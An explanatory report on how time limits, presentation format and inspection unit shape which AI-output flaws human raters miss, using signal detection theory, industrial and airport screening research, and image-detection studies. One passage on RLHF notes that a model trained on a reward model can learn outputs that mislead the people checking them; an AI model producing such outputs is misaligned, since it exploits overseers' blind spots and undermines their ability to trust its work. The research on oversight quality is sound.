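# How presentation format and review speed affect which AI output flaws human raters catch

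## What raters are asked to find and how misses are counted

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs, such as answers, images and chains of reasoning. These raters record how good an output is or what is wrong with it, and developers use the records to evaluate and train models. Both uses depend on raters noticing flaws, meaning actual defects in an output, such as a false fact, an invalid step, an omission or a visual artifact. Raters miss many of these flaws. Some misses are due to what the rater knows, and some to the flaw itself. Others are due to conditions the developer chooses, such as how long the rater has, how the output appears on the screen, and how much of it the rater judges at once. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied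 how small changes in an interface affect what its users do.

### The rating task

Companies seldom publish the details of this work, but *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one OpenAI program based on leaked documents. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review the others' work, according to a document quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

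A rater who sees one output may give it a single score from 1 to 5 or score several qualities separately. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalyzed news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Agreement between two raters scoring the same summary ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the low values partly to scores bunching near the top of the scale. Some raters were also consistently harsher than others.

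More often, the rater sees two outputs side by side and picks one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the options ranged from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. In a third format, raters list the errors or highlight the exact words at fault.

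Rating time depends heavily on the material. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed about 57 seconds on average to judge how helpful or harmless a response was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, raters took 419 seconds when they only chose between two responses and 455 seconds when they also marked passages.

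Those raters set their own pace, but commercial raters often work to a target time. FES, a German political foundation, reports that the AI company agrees an "average handling time" for each type of task in advance, and that this determines the deadlines. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a response. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, more than half of those with a target time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey recorded workers' opinions of their targets and did not count the errors they missed.

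### Where human ratings still enter

Raters' choices shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred responses higher. Finally, they have the language model produce many responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step, so it repeats whatever they systematically overlooked, and the resulting language model's outputs can mislead the people checking them.

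Developers used to rely on human votes for nearly all of this work, but now they use other sources too. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they train models on the result of that check. Models also write most of the example answers that people once wrote. Preference data is less settled. Lambert reports that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic comparisons, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed to Cox that people review model outputs.

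Language models prompted to grade other models' outputs (LLM judges) now do much of the scoring in evaluation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that these judges can sometimes replace human annotators, and offered a statistical test for when the replacement is justified. The test requires a sample of human labels. In guidance reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google warns that LLM judges can pass incorrect or unsafe outputs and can favor longer answers. As Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out, developers also use human labels to train and calibrate the judges. The judges can therefore miss the same flaws that human raters missed.

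### Flaws by what it takes to notice them

Sorting flaws by what a rater has to do to notice them is more useful than sorting them by subject matter when studying the effects of review speed and presentation format.

| What noticing it takes | Example |
|---|---|
| A glance | Garbled lettering in an image; a hand with six fingers |
| Careful reading | A sentence that contradicts the one before it |
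| Comparing distant passages | A total in the conclusion that does not match the figures in the opening |
| Outside knowledge or a test run | A wrong date in a fluent sentence; code that fails on an empty file |
| Knowing what ought to be there | A clinical note that leaves out the patient's allergy |

How easily a rater can find a flaw depends on the rater's knowledge and the rules of the task. A pharmacist may see at a glance that a dose is wrong, while a layperson could miss it however long they looked. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data, could consult search engines and other language models, which made it possible to catch false facts about subjects they did not know. Extra time does little to help a rater who has neither the knowledge nor the tools.

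Omissions differ from other flaws because they leave nothing on the screen to look at. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for machine judges of AI-written clinical notes. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one, where chance is 0.50. Detection of omissions improved when the judge first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each in the note, but it remained poor enough that *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of commercial note-writing products, relies mainly on human reviewers to find them.

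In the one comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This result may not carry over to raters reading answers on unfamiliar topics, because they lack the physicians' knowledge of what the text should contain.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a flaw in the output that the rater reports, a miss is one the rater does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw that is not there. The hit rate is the share of flawed items the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items the rater flags.

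A hit rate means little on its own, because someone who flags everything never misses a flaw. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, and a fair test mixes true but surprising statements with the errors.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, combines the two rates. It supposes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed outputs give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater reports a flaw whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With the usual assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the formulas, which *Sensitivity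 or Criterion?* (2026) also sets out, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The value of c is positive when the rater is reluctant to report flaws and negative when the rater reports them readily. Rates of 0% or 100%, which occur easily in short tests, make z infinite. The standard remedy is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of flaws, so that three hits out of three count as 3.5 out of 4. False alarms are corrected the same way.

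In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) showed 153 people 20 pictures each, one at a time and with no time limit, and asked whether each was real or AI-edited. Participants wrongly called 28.4% of the real photographs edited. They caught 63.8% of the edited pictures that came straight from the editing software, which replaces one region but also slightly re-renders the rest of the image. Since z(63.8%) is 0.353 and z(28.4%) is −0.571, d′ is 0.353 + 0.571 = 0.92, and c is −½(0.353 − 0.571) = 0.11. In the other edited pictures, the researchers had restored the original pixels outside the replaced region. Participants caught 56.2% of these, which gives a d′ of 0.73 and a c of 0.21.

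c rises because the restored pictures resemble real ones more closely, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. The rise does not mean that raters became more reluctant to flag pictures. Their threshold has not moved relative to the real photographs, because the pictures came in random order and both calculations use the same false alarm rate from those photographs.

The study also shows a weakness in counting hits from yes-or-no answers, since a rater can correctly answer "edited" without finding the edit. Among pictures whose edit lay outside the most eye-catching area, restoring the surroundings cut the hit rate by 15.5 percentage points for portraits and by a negligible 0.6 points for indoor scenes. Many people who answered correctly had apparently noticed a slightly distorted face instead of the edit.

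Separating d′ from c changes how other results should be interpreted. Fox and colleagues report that one of their two improved methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean notes, while the other flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.20 for the first method and 1.24 for the second, so nearly all of the difference in catches comes from the criterion, c.

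Training can also make people better at telling AI-generated images from real ones without making them much readier to call an image fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) measured a rise in d′ of 0.36 among intelligence analysts who took a course in spotting such images, with a small shift in criterion that was not statistically significant.

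### What a preference vote leaves out

Most preference data records only a choice between A and B, with no hits or false alarms. Suppose one output is flawed and the other is sound, and two raters are equally able to tell them apart (d′ = 1). The first rater reports flaws readily (c = −0.5) and, judging outputs one at a time, would catch 84% of flaws but also flag half of the sound outputs. The second is reluctant to report flaws (c = 0.5) and would catch 50% and wrongly flag 16%. If both are instead asked which output looks less flawed, the standard model predicts that each will choose the sound one about 76% of the time. This comparison doesn't require a threshold for reporting flaws, so the raters' different thresholds can't be inferred from their votes.

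The votes in that example at least measure sensitivity, because somebody knows which output is flawed and the raters are judging nothing else. Neither condition holds for ordinary preference data. A rater may vote for a flawed answer because they missed the flaw, because they saw it but preferred the answer anyway for being clearer, or because the other answer was worse. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both can be wrong. The rater may also not have been trying. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst output. Adding an "about the same" button reintroduces a threshold, but a developer can't tell whether a rater who presses it saw no difference or wanted strong evidence before choosing. To estimate sensitivity and criterion separately, a developer has to mix outputs with known flaws among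 sound ones and ask for a verdict on each.

### Three conditions that change the count

Review time is the most obvious condition to vary. An experimenter can assign it or record how long raters choose to take, but only assigned time directly supports a causal claim. Raters may take longer because an item is hard or because they are careful, so slower judgments could be associated with either more or fewer missed flaws.

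Manner of appearance covers how text is laid out and whether it arrives all at once or piece by piece as the model writes it. Both can change how a rater reads the same words.

The unit of inspection is the piece of output that a rater sees or judges in one step, such as a sentence, a whole document, a reasoning step or a video clip. It affects how misses are counted as well as the rater. If a document contains four false statements and the rater marks it "inaccurate" after finding one, counting by document gives one hit and no misses, while counting by sentence gives one hit and three misses.

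## Inspection as a search followed by a decision

Long before anyone rated AI outputs, factories had to work out how quickly inspectors could check parts without passing too many bad ones. In 1975 the industrial engineer Colin Drury proposed a two-step model of inspection, based on the inspection of sheet materials. The inspector first searches for a possible defect, then decides whether it counts as one. An inspector can therefore miss a scratch by never looking at the right spot, or see it and wrongly judge it harmless.

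Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger (2006), in *Two-component model of security inspection*, place search and decision in a longer sequence that also includes setting up, presenting the item and responding. Most errors happen in these two steps, which depend on the inspector's own abilities.

### The search curve

The model gives the chance that an inspector has found a flaw after looking for a time t:

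P(found by time t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here a is the share of flaws of that kind that the inspector can find at all by looking, and τ is the search time constant. When t equals τ, the part in brackets is 0.63, so the inspector has found 63% of the findable flaws.

The curve follows from assuming that the inspector's glances land at random, regardless of where earlier ones fell. Suppose an inspector makes three glances a second, and each has a one-in-fifteen chance of landing close enough to a flaw to reveal it. Finding the flaw then takes 15 glances on average, so τ is 5 seconds. A fainter flaw has a lower chance of being found per glance and therefore a longer τ. Ghylin and colleagues report that this random model usually fits inspection data well, although real inspectors partly remember where they have looked. An inspector who covered every area exactly once would instead produce a straight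 line that rises until the scan is complete.

To get the hit rate, multiply the chance of finding the flaw by the chance of calling it a flaw once found.

Hurrying changes which flaws get through as well as how many. Suppose conspicuous flaws have a τ of 5 seconds and subtle ones a τ of 60, both with a = 1, so that unlimited looking would reveal every flaw. After 20 seconds the inspector has found 98% of the conspicuous flaws and 28% of the subtle ones. Another 100 seconds raises the figure for subtle flaws to 86% but adds less than two percentage points for conspicuous ones. If the two kinds are equally common, subtle flaws make up more than 97% of what the inspector has missed at 20 seconds. If the inspector also wrongly dismisses one in ten of the flaws they find, the hit rates for subtle flaws fall to 26% at 20 seconds and 78% at 120.

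Longer inspection also makes false alarms more likely, because a sound item may have marks that look like defects, and an inspector has more time to find one and misjudge it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in which too little time leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms.

### How often inspectors err, and how well the model fits

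See and colleagues put the error rate for most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%. Rates as low as one in a thousand apply mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. They also report, citing See's 2012 review of the field, that misses are much more common than false alarms. In recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to make surface cracks visible, inspectors detected only around 50% of defects.

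In the same paper, Drury reports that the search-and-decision model predicted both hits and false alarms with a correlation above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets. In one test of the model, Ghylin and colleagues had 416 working airport security screeners judge 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. When they fitted the curve to each screener's response times, it accounted for about 80% of the variation on average, for both hits and false alarms.

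Many smooth curves that rise and then level off would fit such data fairly well, so the fit alone doesn't establish that people search and then decide. The timing of errors is stronger evidence, because screeners took about as long over bombs they missed as over harmless bags they correctly cleared. This makes sense if most misses are searches that ended without finding anything. As one would expect, training also made screeners faster. Those who had taken a particular computer-based course averaged 5.7 seconds to a hit, compared with 9.1 seconds for those who hadn't, and in the fitted curves the difference came from both faster searching and faster deciding.

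These screeners chose how long to look, but assigned viewing times seem to give much the same results for simple searches. In *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996), 12 practiced people searched computer-generated displays, sometimes for fixed times and sometimes until they were done. Only one of 15 comparisons between the resulting speed-accuracy measurements showed a significant difference.

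### Working speed and who controls it

In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Drury described seven studies and found similar trade-offs between speed and accuracy regardless of the product. He used these trade-offs to calculate the most economical inspection speed, and from that the number of inspectors a factory needs.

In *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, Schlegel and Beneke (1986) varied how long students could look at a cross made of letter I's on a background of scattered zeros. The cross could be off-center, have one arm too long, or contain a T in place of an I. Students judged 85% of displays correctly when they saw each one for half a second, and 90% when they saw it for a full second. The extra half second raised accuracy from 88% to 95% when they were looking for one known type of flaw, but only from 83% to 86% when any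 of the three might appear. Students who set their own pace took 1.1 seconds on average and got 94% right, but with only six students in each group, their lead over the one-second condition was not statistically significant.

Inspectors who controlled their own pace also did better in other experiments. Schlegel and Beneke describe one from 1975 by McFarling and Heimstra, in which people checked 255 slides of printed circuits in about 52 minutes, or roughly 12 seconds a slide. Those who set their own pace found more defects and rated the work less uncomfortable than those whose slides advanced automatically.

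Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, paired each self-paced inspector with a partner who saw the same circuits at the same moments but had no control over the timing. The self-paced inspectors did better, so slowing down alone does not explain their advantage. Schlegel and Beneke take this to mean that control itself improves performance. The self-paced inspectors may instead have paused on the circuits they personally found hard, while their partners got extra time on those same circuits whether or not they found them hard. Under either explanation, a rater with a fixed time for every answer would do worse than one who could divide the same total time freely.

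Time limits don't always reduce accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* (1986), 12 people learned to sort a simulated product into four quality grades and then worked under six pacing conditions. They maintained their accuracy even though the time limits differed considerably. The difficulty lay mainly in the decision, but even the fastest condition may have left enough time.

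### When searchers give up

An inspector who finds no flaw still has to stop at some point. A few more seconds of looking will often turn up a flaw when flaws are common but almost never when they are rare, so people stop sooner when flaws are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage, and missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff got much the same result when people looked for a tool among photographs of other objects. Misses rose from 10% when half of the displays contained a tool to 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. People also answered about a quarter of a second faster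 just before a miss than just before a hit.

Fleck and Mitroff then gave a second group a key for reversing their previous answer. Misses fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. Many people had evidently recognized the tool just after pressing "absent". But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. Harder searches are the better guide to rating, because someone who spends a minute on an answer is unlikely to miss a flaw through a hasty keypress.

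Early stopping is only part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) summarize eye-tracking studies in which people often failed to look directly at rare targets, and were more likely to dismiss the ones they did look at. Rarity therefore affects both the search and the decision. In their own experiment, 60 people looked for a T among L's, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. The researchers followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger share of the extra misses at low prevalence. It's uncertain how many of those misses mind wandering caused, because the result relies on people's own reports and the researchers controlled prevalence but not mind wandering. People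 also took longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, so a long time on an item doesn't prove that a rater examined it carefully.

The frequency of each kind of flaw matters too. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes an experiment in which people missed more of whichever type of target was rarer, even though the overall rate of targets stayed constant. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who sees many clumsy sentences and almost no invented quotations could likewise become good at catching the sentences but poor at catching the quotations.

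A vague description of what to look for makes this worse. Participants in *How did I miss that?* looked for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When both kinds of target were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When category members made up only a fifth of the targets, the figures were 5% and 37.5%.

In signal detection terms, rarity raises the criterion. Chen and Howe note that studies consistently find this shift but disagree about whether sensitivity also falls. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) describes a similar effect in a factory, where inspectors caught a smaller share of faults when fewer of the incoming goods were faulty. The inspectors were apparently trying to keep the share of faulty goods leaving the factory constant. If 2 faulty items in every 100 always get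 through, inspectors miss 20% of the faults when 10 in 100 are faulty and 50% when 4 are. In the same study, giving inspectors faster feedback on their performance halved the share of faults they missed.

Low prevalence may lead raters to flag more, not less, when the definition of a flaw is loose. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the psychologist Patrick Cox (2026) contrasts two patterns. Rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms, but in some cases people widen a category as clear members of it become scarce. A rater looking for "unhelpful" passages might start to flag milder ones as the bad ones disappear, but the standard for a wrong sum doesn't change with rarity.

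Findings from professional work are mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher estimates that breast cancer screening misses around 20 or 30% of cancers and suggests that rarity may explain about half of those misses.

Slowing people down does little to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A minimum time per answer may therefore do little to help a rater who expects to find no flaws.

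### Long shifts

Mackworth tested watchkeeping during the Second World War and found that performance dropped markedly over successive half hours. Such experiments may overstate how much raters' performance declines. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas screeners examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on. Text usually stays in view for raters too.

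Performance can still change over a shift when images stay in view. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) analyzed the responses of 66 airport screeners who checked X-ray images without breaks for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. As the hours passed, the screeners caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to distinguish bags with threats from bags without them did not change. They also spent less time searching each image. Most of the drop in search time came after the first hour, but detection did not fall significantly below its first-hour level until the third hour.

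Results from other workplaces vary. The same paper describes a four-hour test in which aircraft inspectors took breaks when they liked and showed no decline. Inspectors of chicken carcasses improved as they warmed up, then slowly got worse for more than an hour, ending below their starting level. In a study of penetrant inspection, a three-minute break after every 20 minutes helped during two-hour daytime sessions. See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours.

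### Measuring misses with planted flaws

Nobody can directly count the flaws that every inspector missed, so airports test their screeners with fake threats. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. The share of fake threats that go unreported estimates the miss rate for real ones. If a rater catches 70% of the flaws planted in a batch of AI outputs and also reports 14 real ones, the batch probably contained about 20 real flaws, provided that the planted flaws were as hard to notice as the real ones.

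Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This held even though planted images do not always look realistic. Screeners at another airport had judged about a third of them to be visibly artificial.

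The number of planted items limits how reliably the method can measure any one person. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted items per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 items. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,450 bags to encounter 100 of them. At 57 seconds per response, the average in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a person rating AI output would need about 55 hours to review 3,450 responses.

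Planting flaws more densely would change the behavior a developer is trying to measure. Chen and Howe ran two laboratory versions of breast screening in which real targets appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, two people viewed every image. In the other, one person viewed every image along with many extra images that all contained a target, which raised the overall prevalence to 44%. In the first experiment, people searched for 22.8 seconds before answering "absent" when targets were planted, and for 13.5 seconds when they were not. Across the two experiments, planting tended to produce more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. A miss rate measured with many planted flaws is therefore likely to underestimate the miss rate in ordinary work, where flaws are rarer.

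Tests with planted flaws also measure only how often raters catch the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant. A test that plants only wrong dates and misspelled names can't show how often raters overlook a faulty argument.

### Adding a second inspector

Two inspectors who each catch 80% of flaws should together catch 96% if their misses are independent, because the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same flaws, the pair catches only 80%, the same as one inspector.

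Misses overlap when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that 10% of the flaws are impossible for either inspector to find, and that each inspector catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each still has a hit rate of 80%, but both miss the unfindable 10% and, by chance, another 1%. The pair catches 89%, and adding more inspectors like them could not raise the total above 90%. This ceiling corresponds to a = 0.9 in the search curve.

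Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, found a way to estimate the unfindable share by showing the same person each display twice. If P1 and P2 are the miss rates on the two occasions, and P12 is the share of targets missed both times, the share that the person would miss every time is:

d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

With the figures above (0.2, 0.2 and 0.111), d comes to 0.1, as it should. When the letters in Li and colleagues' displays were clearly visible, d was close to zero, so the misses were random and a second look would have caught most of them. When some of the letters were faint and the background was noisy, people tended to miss the same targets twice. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, traced this to the individual target. In displays that contained one clear and one faint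 target, people missed the same one both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

These experiments compare each person with themselves, but two different people may also miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a target missed by one searcher tended to be missed by the other too. For outputs that require knowledge to judge, who the second rater is probably matters more than the number of raters, because two laypeople will overlook many of the same flaws, while a pharmacist and a programmer will overlook different ones.

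A second inspector can also add false alarms. If each inspector independently flags 10% of sound items by mistake, and a flag from either is enough, the pair flags 19% of sound items. The Australian breast screening service that Chen and Howe describe limits this by sending disagreements between two radiologists to a third.

### Where the model fits text badly

People search a photograph in almost any order, but they mostly read an answer from beginning to end. A rater who reads a 600-word answer at 240 words a minute and stops after one minute cannot catch a flaw in the last 360 words, however obvious it is. A rater who skims the whole answer in that minute behaves more like the searcher in Drury's model and will catch conspicuous flaws throughout, but may miss subtle ones.

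Contradictions between distant passages fit the model even less well, because neither passage is wrong by itself. A text of 10 sentences contains 45 pairs, and one of 30 contains 435. Raters don't compare every pair, but because the number of pairs grows faster than the length of the text, τ for such flaws probably would too.

The biggest difference is in *a*. Ghylin and colleagues distinguish errors that more time can cure, which produce the rising part of the curve, from errors due to a lack of information, which set the level at which it flattens out. A fluent sentence with a wrong date takes a few seconds to read, and after that a rater who doesn't know the right date has nothing more to find. The result is the same whether this counts as a failed search (a low *a*) or a wrong decision, because a hit-rate curve shows only the product of the two success probabilities.

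Helping people look in the right places is therefore of limited use for such flaws, because a rater who has read every sentence has already looked there. In *Errors in visual search: How can we reduce them?*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) found that people missed fewer of the faintest targets when every letter in a display had a box around it, mainly because the boxes drew their eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped.

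Suppose a rater knows enough to notice 30% of the factual errors in a set of answers, with a τ of 5 seconds. The rater catches 29% of them in 20 seconds and 30% in 120, so the extra time adds almost nothing. If the rater also has a search engine that makes another 50% of the errors findable, with a τ of 60 seconds because looking things up is slow, the totals become 44% at 20 seconds and 73% at 120. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that extra time and access to reference material help much more together than either does alone.

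## Time limits and the flaws they hide

### Pictures shown for a set time

If the search curve holds for AI outputs, a rater in a hurry should miss the subtle flaws first. In the most direct test of this, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*) ran a public website where visitors judged whether each picture was a real photograph or AI-generated. After a visitor had judged five pictures, the site randomly assigned each later picture a viewing limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. A message announced the limit, and the countdown started when the visitor clicked to reveal the picture. Random assignment spread hard pictures and careful visitors about evenly across the limits, so differences in accuracy between them reflect the limit itself.

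The main phase of the study collected 539,749 judgments from 37,568 people on 450 generated pictures and 149 photographs.

| Viewing time | Accuracy on generated pictures | Share of generated pictures on which people did not clearly beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | 82% | 17% |

Half of the ten-point gain came from the first four extra seconds. Accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 72% at 1 second to 77% at 5 seconds, but then leveled off.

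If "AI-generated" counts as reporting a flaw, visitors who had 1 second to look had a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 28% (d′ = 1.17). The rates were 77% and 23% at 5 seconds (d′ = 1.48), and 82% and about 23% at 20 seconds (d′ of about 1.65). The criterion moved only from 0 to about −0.09, so the extra time made people better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones but hardly more willing to call a picture fake. False alarms fell between 1 and 5 seconds and then held steady, whereas the factory research suggests they should rise as inspection goes on. Twenty seconds may be too short for that increase to appear.

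The averages hide large differences between pictures. The researchers single out three generated pictures that most people mistook for photographs after 1 second but identified as generated after 20 seconds. Accuracy on them rose from 27% to 70%, from 38% to 65% and from 44% to 82%.

Kamali and colleagues also compared three types of flaw. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and overlong necks, and stylistic flaws include waxy skin and a film-poster look. Functional flaws are objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. After 1 second, people correctly identified 55% of pictures with functional flaws, 59% of those with anatomical flaws and 60% of those with stylistic flaws. After 5 seconds, the figures were 60%, 63% and 63%. Between 1 second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional flaws and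 by 11% for each of the other two types.

The paper does not state whether those last figures are percentage points or proportional increases. If they are points, functional flaws went from the hardest type to catch to the easiest, at 73%, with the others at 70% and 71%. If they are proportional, functional flaws only caught up with the others, and all three types ended up between 65% and 67%. Either way, functional flaws gained the most from unlimited time, and most of their extra gain came after the fifth second. Someone who spends five seconds on each picture would get a good part of the benefit of extra time for odd hands and waxy skin, but would still miss many functional flaws such as slack guitar strings.

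The researchers suggest that functional flaws take longer to notice because they often lie away from the main subject and recognizing them requires familiarity with the object. Visitors' comments fit this explanation. When asked why a picture looked AI-generated, visitors mentioned anatomy in 61% of comments and functional problems in only 21%. Yet in the 218 harder pictures that the researchers annotated, functional flaws were slightly more common than anatomical ones (59% against 51%). The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier pictures, but it suggests that people check faces and hands first and look at the surrounding objects only if time remains.

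The experiment probably understates the contrast between flaws that show at a glance and flaws that don't. The researchers selected pictures that did not look fake at first sight, and they excluded any picture that people identified more than 80% of the time from the analysis by flaw type. Many pictures also contained several types of flaw. As in Nebioglu and colleagues' study of edited photographs, a visitor could answer correctly without noticing the flaw the researchers had recorded.

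The results for 20 seconds and no limit may match because 20 seconds was enough for visitors to find everything they could, or because many visitors without a limit moved on well before 20 seconds. Only a longer assigned time, such as 60 seconds, with visitors unable to answer earlier, could separate these explanations, and even then some people would stop looking before the time was up.

### When raters choose their own time

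Most studies record how long people take instead of setting a time limit. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people completed 233 rounds of a quiz with 20 pictures each. They averaged 7.33 seconds per picture and got 54% right, barely better than guessing. Slower answers were more accurate than quick ones, which were close to chance, and people with higher scores tended to take longer over the whole round. Pavão concludes that deliberate inspection improved performance.

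Looking longer may make people better raters, but the times recorded in Pavão's data can't establish that. People who take the quiz seriously may look longer and also know more about how image generators fail. Making a careless visitor wait 15 seconds would not give them that knowledge.

Difficulty can distort the relationship in the opposite direction. Suppose half the pictures in a set have an obvious flaw, and people judge these in 4 seconds with 95% accuracy. They spend 20 seconds on each of the others and get 60% right, though they would have got only 52% right in 4 seconds. The extra time helped, yet the slow answers are much less accurate than the fast ones. A developer who saw only the log of times and scores might conclude that raters should trust their first impressions.

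In real data, more time sometimes goes with lower accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on items where the AI's recommendation was wrong, but still did worse on them than on the others. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money for mistakes took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but the threat reduced their overall accuracy.

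It is hard to set a time limit from logs of ordinary rating work. If raters who spend under a minute on an answer report few flaws, the answers may have been sound, the raters may have been careless, or a minute may be too short. A developer could test whether time is the cause by randomly assigning different limits to raters working on the same answers with known flaws.

### The time one full read takes

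It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment on text, assigning reading times and counting missed flaws by type. Reading speed at least sets a lower bound on the time a rater needs. A common estimate for adults reading English non-fiction silently is about 240 words a minute. The table applies that speed to three rating tasks, each with a 50-word prompt.

| What the rater has to read | Words | Time for one read |
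|---|---|---|
| Prompt and one 300-word answer | 350 | 1 min 28 s |
| Prompt and two 300-word answers | 650 | 2 min 43 s |
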